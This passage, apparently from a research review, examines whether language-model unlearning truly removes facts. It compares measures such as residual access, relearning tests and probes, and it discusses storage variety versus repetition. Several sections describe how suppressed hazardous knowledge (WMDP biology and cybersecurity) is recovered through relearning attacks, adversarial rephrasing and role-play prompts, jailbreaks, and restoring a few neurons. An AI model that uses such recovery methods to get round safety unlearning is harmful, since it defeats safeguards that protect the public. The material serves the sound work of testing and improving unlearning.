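A step towards forgetting France's capital would therefore affect knowledge of Spain's capital more than knowledge of France's capital in any other language. Shared spelling doesn't explain the pattern, because "Paris" is spelled the same in Portuguese and English. Sondej and Yang suggest that similar small words, such as "is", "ist" and "es", help explain it. They conclude that unlearning would have to cover languages such as Russian and Portuguese separately.

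These figures are similarities between weight changes, and nobody tested what the model could still recall afterwards. They also describe a single fact in a small model. But they do show how a change aimed at one fact can have a broad effect for the wrong reason. For a single token, the change to a layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations that enter the layer and the gradient that comes back to it. The cosine between two such changes is

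cos(a₁, a₂) · cos(g₁, g₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations for the two sentences and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients. Both cosines are high when two sentences ask for a capital city in the same form. The network can make "Paris" less likely by losing its grip on what "capital" means, or on the expectation that a name follows "is", without losing the connection between France and Paris.

A direction that several contexts share may be tied to one fact or common to many different facts. Removal needs to target the first kind and avoid the second. CIR tries to do this by finding the directions that appear most often across the training texts and projecting them out before it computes each weight update, which should leave only what is specific to the target.

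A small test with the Paris sentence supports the idea. Sondej and Yang tried to affect the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris" without affecting the sentence about Madrid, and used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to identify what to leave unchanged. When they blocked individual weights, the effect on the Madrid sentence was 33% of the effect on the paraphrase. When they blocked whole rows and columns of weights, it was 5%. The two English wordings of the Paris fact evidently had something in common that the Madrid sentence lacked, as we would expect if they shared a single record of the fact.

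They tested the full method on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 questions from WMDP on biology and 203 on cybersecurity, and stopped unlearning once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Then they trained the model on 80% of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%. After this attack, accuracy on the biology questions was still lower than it had originally been, by about 80 times as much as with the best rival method. For cybersecurity the ratio was about 30. (A ratio of 80 means that the rival's lasting effect was less than one percentage point.)

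Across 50 other runs, the attack reversed most of the forgetting that came after the 0.1% limit and almost none of the forgetting before it. Sondej and Yang propose that careless unlearning breaks general representations, which training on any related facts then repairs. If so, a fact can seem to vanish in every wording because the network has lost something general that all the wordings need, and repairing that can bring the fact back in every wording.

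That possibility also affects the language experiments. Their forget set contained 400 questions about 20 authors, so the part that Lizzo and Heck found in every language could include something general about answering such questions. UNLEARN is designed to exclude these overlaps, but only a relearning test would show how well it does so. The evidence is still best described by a fact having one part that is shared across contexts and other parts specific to each context. The size of the shared part seems to vary widely between pairs of languages, and there is little direct evidence about its size for paraphrases in one language.

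Sondej and Yang had 20 sentences written for each WMDP question but used only three, because using more made unlearning worse. This complicates the advice to paraphrase the forget set, though they suspect that the first sentences were better than the later ones.

### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

A dispute in late 2026 about a network's units, also called neurons, bears on what "distributed" means. Since about 2020, many researchers have believed in superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. If that is right, we could list the neurons that help to recall a fact and still know little about what else those neurons do.

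Nick Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for mixed neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which both have. Other apparent mixtures grew from a single idea. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

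He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how far one looks into weak activations. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then published the technical work behind the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable".

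Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, was less impressed. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* also reports his concern that even if researchers can explain some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that the explanation is complete.

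The main comparison in the debate is also unreliable. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from there to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The closest comparison is Cammarata's recount for the same model, in which he judged that about 70% of 500 sampled neurons had one main meaning.

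This dispute matters less for unlearning than Nanda's concern about completeness. Even if Cammarata is right, the V-shape neuron is used for both cats and cars, so switching it off would affect both. A neuron with one clear meaning can still take part in many facts, so removing one fact safely requires knowing everything else the change will affect.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so its storage was distributed but still interpretable.

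One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove one of these facts would also weaken the other.

Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths, which gives some support to the view that removal has to block more than one thing. But these paths are inside the network, and a single question can use several of them, so they are not evidence that each context in which a fact is learned creates its own trace. One could test this directly by teaching a network some facts in one wording and others in ten, repeating each fact equally often, and comparing the neurons it uses to recall them. If the linear memory is a fair guide, recall of facts learned in ten wordings should depend more on neurons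 that respond to every wording and less on neurons that respond to only one.

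## Has the knowledge gone, or has it only stopped showing?

The studies behind the three views measured forgetting in different ways. Wu and colleagues mostly used the probability of a key word, Xiang and colleagues had a language model grade the answers, and Skow and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer. The choice of measure can affect which kind of stored knowledge looks harder to remove, because a fact learned in many contexts usually starts out easier to retrieve. Some measures also detect only knowledge that still appears in a network's answers, while others can detect knowledge that no longer does.

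### Repeating the question

The weakest test is to ask the network the questions in the forget set and read its replies. This shows what an ordinary user would get, but it can't distinguish removal from suppression. TOFU's forget quality metric goes a little further by comparing the network's probabilities with those of a model trained only on the retain set, but it still relies on plain questions.

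In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) checked whether networks with a high forget quality also withstand more determined questioning. They taught TOFU to a Llama model with three billion weights, then made it unlearn two of the dataset's authors. For the unlearning, they used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which resembles NPO but also trains the network to give plausible substitute answers.

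A second model then rewrote the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles, including role-play and multiple choice, and revised the attempts that failed. A third model graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any grade above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Network | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | not given | 87.5% |
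| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The SimNPO network was almost indistinguishable, by the standard measure, from one that had never trained on the two authors. But when the questions were altered, it still produced nearly as many of the answers as before unlearning. Multiple-choice questions recovered between 45% and 70% of the answers, depending on the method, and the most effective question styles recovered up to 95%.

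However, these recovery rates are probably too high. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the grades and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the network had made up its answer. For example, it described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and still got a grade of 0.74. The third was a correct answer that narrowly missed the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but revising every failed attempt creates more chances for a wrong answer to pass. Gupta and colleagues also report no recovery rate for a retain-only model, so nobody knows how many of these answers a network could guess.

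Their results weakly suggest that how a fact is stored is not the main factor in how well it survives unlearning. Most answers leaked under every method, but how strongly an answer leaked under one method was only weakly related to how strongly it leaked under another, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. If storage were the main factor, the same facts should have leaked most strongly under every method. But TOFU presents all its facts in much the same way, so there was little difference in storage to detect, and noisy grades would weaken any correlation.

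### New wordings and extra steps

Ordinary paraphrases are a gentler test, and in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* they rarely brought back forgotten facts. Scores on the forget set never differed by more than 3.7 percentage points between the original and reworded questions. Knowledge that the networks were supposed to keep was more sensitive to wording, with gaps of up to 20.7 points. Testing with only the original wording may therefore measure forgetting fairly accurately but overstate how much other knowledge a network has kept.

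The results probably differ from those of Gupta and colleagues because the requests were changed in different ways. A paraphrase changes only the wording of a request, whereas their second model was used to get an answer and could learn from failed attempts.

A question can also rely on a fact without asking for it. For example, answering "What is the occupation of Reid Perry's father?" requires knowing who Reid's father is. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with questions of this type and found that the answers still revealed supposedly forgotten facts. Attempts to recover these facts sometimes worked better on multi-step questions than on direct ones. A fact learned in several contexts may well be involved in answering more of these multi-step questions, so direct questions could miss more of what the network still knows.

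### Other languages

Researchers often report a separate score for each language, which can hide how much knowledge is still available overall. Suppose a network should have forgotten 100 facts but still answers ten of them in English and ten in French. Someone who asks in both languages can get ten facts if the two sets are the same, but 20 if they have no facts in common.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, introduced the Knowledge Persistence Score to capture this. For a base language a and another language b, it starts from

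ps(a, b) = facts forgotten in a but still answered in b / facts forgotten in a

The Knowledge Persistence Score for language a is the average of ps(a, b) over the other languages in the comparison. A lower score is better. In the example, ps(English, French) is 0 if the surviving facts are the same and 10/90, or 0.11, if they are different.

Hwang and colleagues invented 200 people and wrote 19 questions about each in ten languages. They used eight of the languages for both teaching and unlearning. They used the other two, Afrikaans and Spanish, only for testing whether knowledge had spread to languages in which the network had never seen the facts.

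After unlearning in English, Xiang and colleagues' three-language Qwen network scored 4 in English and 83 in Russian. If we read those scores as percentages of facts, then of every 100 facts, 96 were forgotten in English and at least 79 of those were still available in Russian, so ps(English, Russian) is at least 0.82.

A low score is weaker evidence, because the calculation ignores facts that the network still answers in the base language. A method that removed one of 100 facts everywhere and left the other 99 untouched would score a perfect 0. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second score, which measures how well forgetting separates the facts to remove from the facts to keep. The formula also ignores what the network could do before unlearning. A network that learned a fact only in English and could never state it in Chinese gets a low score for that language pair however badly the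 unlearning went, which would make narrowly stored facts look easier to remove.

The most reassuring result from Gupta and colleagues has the same problem. They translated their 40 questions into seven languages and found that only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) revealed the answer. The rate was highest in German, at 10%, and was 0% in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But they give no rate for the original model in those languages. They had taught it the facts in English, and the Qwen network that Xiang and colleagues taught in English scored only 10 to 15 in other languages before any unlearning. The low rate may just mean that the model could rarely answer in those languages even before unlearning.

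Two details make this more likely. First, the German rate was exactly 10% under all four unlearning methods, although the methods' results differed when the questions were altered in English. Second, Gupta and colleagues detected leaks in this test by counting the words a reply shared with the reference answer, and they describe translating the questions but not the answers. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored close to zero.

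The language of the answer matters in other studies too. When *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* forced networks to answer in a different language from the question, a similar measure of word overlap on the forgotten facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024 in one setting and from 0.042 to 0.020 in another. Changing the answer language may only make the network worse at expressing what it knows, so it is not always a harder test for an unlearning method. By contrast, Xiang and colleagues got more correct answers to foreign-language questions from English-taught networks by asking for replies in English. A good test has to include the languages in which the network learned to give the answer.

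### The probability of the answer

A network may reply "I'm not sure" while still giving the true answer a substantial probability. To detect this, researchers supply the correct answer one token at a time and record how likely the network considered each token. For an answer of n tokens, Skow and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both use

p = P(answer | question)^(1/n)

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

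The measure can detect knowledge that doesn't show in the replies, but it can also overstate forgetting. For example, if an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, then p is 0.90. If unlearning cuts the first token's probability to 0.0001 and leaves the other nine unchanged, p falls to 0.36, even though the network would still be likely to complete the answer if given the first token. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in TOFU, where unlearning had suppressed the stock opening of the answers more than the names that followed.

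A raw probability is also hard to interpret without knowing where it started and where a retain-only model would be. Skow and colleagues combine the three in a measure called residual access:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_U is the score after unlearning, p_FT is the score before unlearning, when the network had learned the facts, and p_O is the score of the retain-only model. An R of 0 means the unlearned network matches the retain-only model, and an R of 1 means unlearning left the score unchanged. A negative value means the network gives the true answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it.

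Suppose one network learned a fact in many contexts and gives it a score of 0.90, while another learned the same fact in one context and gives it 0.50. After unlearning, the scores are 0.26 and 0.18. A retain-only model would score 0.10 in both cases.

| Measure | Varied storage | Single storage |
|---|---|---|
| Score before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score after unlearning | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Amount lost | 0.64 | 0.32 |
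| Share of the starting score left | 29% | 36% |
| Residual access, R | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Varied storage seems to have made the fact harder to remove if we compare final scores, since more is left, but easier if we compare the amount lost or the share of the starting score left. The two networks don't differ in residual access, because unlearning closed 80% of the gap to the retain-only model in both.

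If the varied fact had fallen to 0.22 instead of 0.26, its R would be 0.15, and it would be the easier of the two to remove, even though its final score would still be higher than that of the fact stored once. Norm-AUC corrects for the starting score but doesn't subtract the retain-only level, so it can favor varied storage in the same way as the fourth row.

### What residual access does to the earlier results

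The strongest evidence for the first view still holds after this correction. Xiang and colleagues unlearned facts in English from two Gemma networks, one taught only in English and one taught in five languages, including German. The German score fell from 86 to 13 in the English-only network and from 97 to 27 in the five-language network. Residual access was therefore 0.15 and 0.28 if the retain-only score was 0, or 0.04 and 0.20 if it was 10. In both cases, the network taught in German kept more of its access to the facts.

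The same calculation is unreliable for Chinese, where the English-taught network started at only 12 and fell to 8. R is 0.60 with a retain-only score of 2, but 0.20 with a score of 7. When a network barely knew the fact in a language, the denominator is tiny and R means very little. Skow and colleagues counted a network as having sufficient access to the facts in a language only if the probability was at least 0.10 and training had raised it by at least 0.05. About 54% of the languages met that standard when both question and answer were in a language other than the one in which the network learned the facts.

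Farashah and colleagues give retain-only scores, which makes residual access (R) easier to calculate. After unlearning in English, their network scored 0.24 in French, compared with 0.10 for a retain-only model, so R is about 0.17. In Hindi the scores were 0.86 and 0.31, so R is between 0.82 and 0.93. The high retain-only score in Hindi explains only a small part of what remained there.

The residual access given by the formula depends heavily on the recovery rate of a retain-only model, which is missing from the study by Gupta and colleagues. The recovery rate in that study was 87.5% before unlearning and 72.8% after NPO. Residual access is 0.78 if a retain-only model would have reached 20% under the same questioning, but 0.47 if lenient grading and lucky guesses would have brought it to 60%.

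### Comparing networks at equal forgetting

Two networks can also differ because unlearning has gone further in one of them. Suppose both get 40 steps of gradient ascent in English, after which the first has lost 98% of its access in English and the second has lost 80%. If the second answers more questions in French, its French route may be more durable, or the unlearning may be unfinished. This is a particular risk in studies of storage diversity, because networks trained in more contexts have often been trained on each fact more times and may need more unlearning steps.

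Skow and colleagues deal with this by fixing the amount of forgetting in advance. They save the network at frequent intervals and calculate its progress in each language of the forget set:

progress = (p_FT − p_t) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p_t is the score at the moment of saving. They keep the earliest version whose progress averages at least 95% across those languages, with no language below 90%, and only then measure residual access elsewhere. Without such a rule, they note, a method can look thorough because it has gone too far and reduced the network to gibberish, or look gentle because it has hardly forgotten anything.

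Unlearning has progressed 80% for each of the two facts in the table. If the table's scores were measured in the language of the forget set, the rule would require unlearning to continue until they reached 0.14 and 0.12. The Gemma comparison already comes close to meeting the rule, since the two networks' English scores had fallen to 3 and 0.

Comparing facts at equal levels of forgetting hides how much effort it took to reach that level. If a fact with varied storage needs three times as many steps to reach 95% forgetting, the extra steps are surely part of what makes it hard to remove, and they may damage other knowledge. A fair comparison would report the number of steps and the damage at the matched point, as well as the residual access.

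### Right answers that still rank first

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap also used the probabilities of answer texts in a study published in November 2026, a sequel to their work on neurons. According to the news site Infobae, they examined 23 publicly available versions of models that other people had put through unlearning. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark, each with four answer options. On the standard test, the unlearned models' accuracy had dropped towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up.

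Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right. Those models still contained the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, even though their standard scores had fallen.

The researchers describe two ways in which unlearning produced the low scores. In one, the methods that did best on the standard test acted like a hidden trigger. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity but still responded weakly to other text. The output of these neurons added noise that disrupted the calculation of an answer without erasing the knowledge it used.

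With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR, by contrast, the model seemed to reach the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues' finding that unlearning mostly changed the late layers of Qwen. These four methods also had side effects on ordinary text as well as on text about cybersecurity.

In some of the models, undoing the changes to a small group of neurons brought back lost answers, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000, and that the recovery was partial. Since restoring so few neurons brought answers back, most of the knowledge was probably still in the network.

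The result has limits. "Most" could mean anything over half, where guessing would give a quarter, and a model with no training in cybersecurity might often pick the most plausible answer from its wording. Infobae reports that the study did not test whether the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack. In the other nine models, a lower ranking could mean either removal or more effective noise. Inc. Russia notes that the findings concern particular models and methods and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

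They also don't show whether widely stored knowledge is harder to remove than narrowly stored knowledge. Models presumably learn about cybersecurity from many documents, so the study shows that widely stored knowledge often survives unlearning, but it didn't test narrowly stored knowledge for comparison.

### Reading the activations

A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, can sometimes find a fact that has no visible effect on the replies or on the probability of the answer. If the network computes an answer in its middle layers and suppresses it later, a probe trained on the middle layers may still detect it. Many researchers therefore regard probes as a deeper test than questioning.

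Probes miss a good deal of the knowledge left in a network's weights, though, because they read only its activations. If unlearning floods the activations with noise whenever a topic comes up, a probe picks up that noise instead of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks can still get the knowledge out of those models. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has been removed, even though a successful one is good evidence that it was only suppressed.

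Probes could also make a comparison of stored knowledge misleading. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could predict a person's employer from the name alone when the network had learned varied biographies of that person, but not when it had learned only one. A probe at the name would score higher on the first network both before and after unlearning, so its scores would need the same correction for starting level as any others.

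### Relearning

The most demanding of these tests is to retrain the network after unlearning and measure what it regains. If it regains a fact much faster than a network that never learned it, some trace of the fact must have survived. This idea goes back to early research on memory in neural networks.

The speed of relearning is hard to interpret on its own. Deeb and Roger observe that there is no reliable standard for how many training steps would indicate hidden knowledge, and some unlearning methods are designed to slow any further training. Retraining may also teach the network the fact from scratch. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the network, which makes unlearning look less effective than it was. They also found that results varied considerably between tasks.

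In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids reteaching. They started from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a network has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, a network that had fully lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the usual random variation in training. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

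I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate directly how much knowledge remains in a large network's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They chose facts that were independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then retrained the network on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a network work out the year of another. If the network had lost the 157 facts, it should still have had to guess them, so any answers that returned must have come from the weights.

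They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. For the main results they used only unlearning runs that had cost the network no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned network after retraining / accuracy of the original network after the same retraining

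For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge that seemed forgotten had only been suppressed, and retraining the model on some of the facts made the rest accessible again.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it makes unlearning look somewhat less effective than residual access does. Suppose the original network gets 80% right on a test with four options, and the unlearned one gets 70.4%. The recovery rate is 70.4/80, or 0.88. Guessing alone would get 25%, so residual access is (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 0.83. The correction hardly changes the conclusion here, but it could if the original network had known less.

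Even this test can't prove that knowledge is gone. A high recovery rate shows that knowledge survived, but a low rate could mean that unlearning suppressed each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts didn't restore the others. Deeb and Roger therefore say only that low accuracy makes it probable that little information is left.

An experimenter could compare kinds of storage in this way by teaching a network one set of facts in a single context and another set in several, making it forget both sets equally, retraining it on part of each set and testing it on the rest. A model trained only on the retained data would need the same retraining, to show how much of the result came from guessing. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues made this comparison.

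Deeb and Roger tested unlearning both on knowledge from the model's original training and on random birth years for made-up names, which they taught the model themselves. Their results suggest that tests on facts taught in this way overestimate how well unlearning withstands retraining. Most experiments on storage diversity rely on such facts, so knowledge from original training may come back more easily than those experiments imply. The difference could be due to the greater variety of the original training texts, but the model probably also saw well-known dates far more often than the invented birth years.

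## Is it variety or repetition that matters?

A fact that appears in many contexts has usually also appeared many times, so if it is hard to remove from a network, either the variety or the repetition could be responsible. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) make the most direct case for repetition in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, concluding that facts that appear more often in training are harder to unlearn. But the frequent facts in their main experiment also had more wordings, so the result doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

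### Ten biographies against one

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote six-sentence biographies by choosing one of 50 sentence patterns for each fact. For the employer, one pattern used "was employed at" and another used "thrived in his career at". The program also wrote six plain questions about each person.

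The researchers divided the people into four groups:

- Half were people to be kept. The networks trained on their biographies and on the questions about them.
- A sixth formed the frequent group, with ten biographies each and no questions in training.
- Another sixth formed the rare group, with one biography each and no questions.
- The remaining people, who also had one biography each and no questions, served to measure side effects.

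They trained four GPT-2 models from scratch on this data, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights, and made 100 passes over it. The networks learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly. They also scored around 80% on questions about people whose questions they had never seen, with little difference between the frequent and rare groups by the end. (The scores measure how closely the words of a reply match the correct answer.)

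Krishnan and colleagues then tried to remove one kind of fact at a time, such as employers, from either the frequent or the rare group. The forget set contained only questions, and they did not use the biographies in unlearning. They tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which teaches the network to reply "I don't know".

In the smallest network, gradient ascent on the employers pushed the question score well below 20% for both groups, so the questions alone showed no effect of frequency. But when the researchers had the network continue a biography from its opening, it kept about 20 points more of its score for the frequent group than for the rare one. Scores on people outside the forget set fell too, by about 25% on questions and 10% on biographies.

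SimNPO produced a similar pattern. But after refusal training, the biography score stayed at 98% or more for both groups. The networks had probably just memorized a new reply to the questions, which left the biographies intact no matter how often they had appeared.

The frequent facts remained harder to unlearn in all four sizes of network. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger networks also lost more of their ability to answer the questions while keeping more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened. Even the largest network is tiny by current standards, and a trend over four sizes is weak evidence of how models hundreds of times larger would behave.

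### Real facts in a larger model

To see whether the effect occurs outside invented data, Krishnan and colleagues turned to OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-weight model whose training texts are public. They took three sets of real facts and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in those texts. Then they compared the frequent facts with the rare ones:

| Facts | Median count, rare | Median count, frequent | Ratio |
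|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed questions drawn from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

Beijing and China appeared together about 28 million times, for example, and Oranjestad and Aruba about 44,000 times.

After unlearning, the researchers tested the model in two ways. They asked it reworded questions, and they showed it questions with the correct answers and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". Scores for rare facts consistently fell further on both tests. For frequent facts, either the score on reworded questions fell less, or it fell but the true-or-false score stayed at 99% or more, meaning the model had stopped giving the answer but could still identify it as correct.

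These counts are a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in the model's training data. The books classed as rare include *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, whose full title appeared near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, presumably because few people write it out. Othello and Shakespeare must have appeared together in the data far more often.

Frequent real facts also appear in more varied contexts than rare ones and are connected to more other facts. A capital mentioned millions of times appears in news reports, travel guides and school tests. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* that models forgot claims from research papers more readily when the papers were less deeply rooted in the training data. But well-rooted claims have presumably appeared both more often and in more forms, so this result does not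 separate repetition from variety either.

### What the extra copies contained

Invented biographies should have avoided this problem, since the experimenters controlled every text. But when Krishnan and colleagues gave each person in the frequent group ten biographies, they drew new sentence patterns for each one. Ten random draws from 50 patterns give about nine different ones on average:

50 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 9.1

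A fact about someone in the frequent group was therefore repeated ten times as often as a rare one and had about nine times the storage diversity. The paraphrase experiment by Wu and colleagues has the same flaw.

Either repetition or variety could explain the result. Repetition may strengthen a fact in a way that accuracy doesn't show. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 99% and one that gives it 99.99% will both almost always answer correctly. But to bring that probability down to 50%, unlearning has to lower the log-odds by 4.6 in the first network and by 9.2 in the second. Variety may instead have given the network more routes to the frequent facts, so that more routes survived unlearning with a forget set made only of questions.

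The test may also have favored the frequent group a little. Krishnan and colleagues drew sentence patterns again for the biography test, apparently from the same 50 used in training. If so, the test would repeat a pattern from that person's training biographies about 18% of the time in the frequent group and 2% of the time in the rare group.

The linear memory described earlier gives a weak reason to suspect that repetition is what matters. When the forget set uses an unseen wording and ρ is 0.5, that memory keeps 75% of its response for a fact stored in one context and 55% for a fact stored in nine. Variety alone would therefore have made the frequent facts lose more, but they lost less. Repetition has no effect in that memory, so something the memory leaves out would have to explain this result.

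Research on image-recognition networks may seem to settle the question, because Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, describe earlier work in which more strongly memorized examples were harder to unlearn. But that work defines the memorization of an example as

P(correct after training with it) − P(correct after training without it)

The score is high for odd examples that nothing else in the data supports. If a fact appears in ten biographies, removing one of them hardly changes what the network learns, so each biography would score close to zero. The finding is about unusual examples and doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training data.

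### Studies that hold repetition fixed

No published study of unlearning or knowledge editing seems to have varied the number of wordings and the number of exposures separately. The closest evidence is about ordinary forgetting, where a network gradually loses a fact while it trains on other things.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the original training of OLMo-7B and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The network saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical wording or in a new paraphrase each time. Repetition was therefore 10 in both conditions, while storage diversity was 1 with identical wording and 10 with paraphrases.

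After the last exposure, the researchers tracked how much of the gain in log-probability remained. Between steps t₁ and t₂, the remaining share fell by roughly

a · log(t₂/t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. They measured a at three stages of the model's training. In each pair below, the first figure is for identical texts and the second for paraphrases.

| Test | Early | Middle | Late |
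|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence from the passage | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.18 |
| The same sentence reworded | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.23 | 0.21, 0.21 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.18, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.19 |

Forgetting was slower after paraphrases than after identical texts in seven of the nine comparisons, equal in one and faster in one. With repetition held fixed, variety seems to have made knowledge somewhat more durable, at least until late in training. However, identical texts had produced the larger initial gain, even on reworded sentences, and the two conditions ended at a similar level. Ordinary training also doesn't target the fact, so the result may not hold for methods designed to remove it.

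The materials for a better test already exist. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the *Hubble* models from scratch on ordinary web text with extra passages inserted. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained most of the models on exact copies, but two, with one billion and eight billion weights, on differently worded versions of the inserted biographies and test questions. For biographies inserted many times, the eight-billion-weight model was better at giving personal details from a name alone than the corresponding model trained on exact copies.

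Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, but only on a model trained on exact copies and only on passages it had seen 256 times. None of the methods lowered the model's performance on those passages to that of a model that had never seen them without also harming other knowledge. Running the same methods on the exact-copy and paraphrase models, at equal numbers of copies, would compare one wording with many while holding repetition fixed. This would be a fairly easy first step because all of the models are public.

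### An experiment that would separate them

A full test would vary both the number of wordings and the total number of exposures. Suppose an experimenter invents several thousand people, with one fact about each, and assigns the facts at random to six conditions. Each fact has 1, 4 or 16 wordings, and the network sees it 16 or 64 times in total. The table shows how often the network sees each wording.

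| Number of wordings | 16 exposures in total | 64 exposures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 |

Sixteen exposures should be enough to leave a lasting trace. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that as few as ten presentations of an invented fact that conflicted with common knowledge were enough for a model to retain some of the fact's keywords through further training on other text. The exposures in every condition should be spread evenly through training, because Wei and colleagues found that their models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

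Random assignment is necessary because some facts are easier to remove than others, however they are stored. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning worked 2.4 to 3.7 points better on examples that scored as easy on its difficulty measure than on the usual selection. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) found that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than common nouns. Each condition should therefore have the same mix of names, occupations and other kinds of answer. Better still, the experimenter could train several networks and assign each fact to a different condition in each, so that every fact is compared with itself.

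Before unlearning, the experimenter would test every fact in wordings absent from both the training texts and the forget sets. Skipping this step could ruin the comparison, since a network may have learned a fact but fail to produce it in a new form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), networks trained on facts only as statements answered correctly 0% of the time when the request was a list and 2.4% when it was a statement ending in a colon.

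Three kinds of forget set would then test the effect of the removal request:

- one of the wordings the network trained on;
- one wording it has never seen;
- all of the wordings it trained on.

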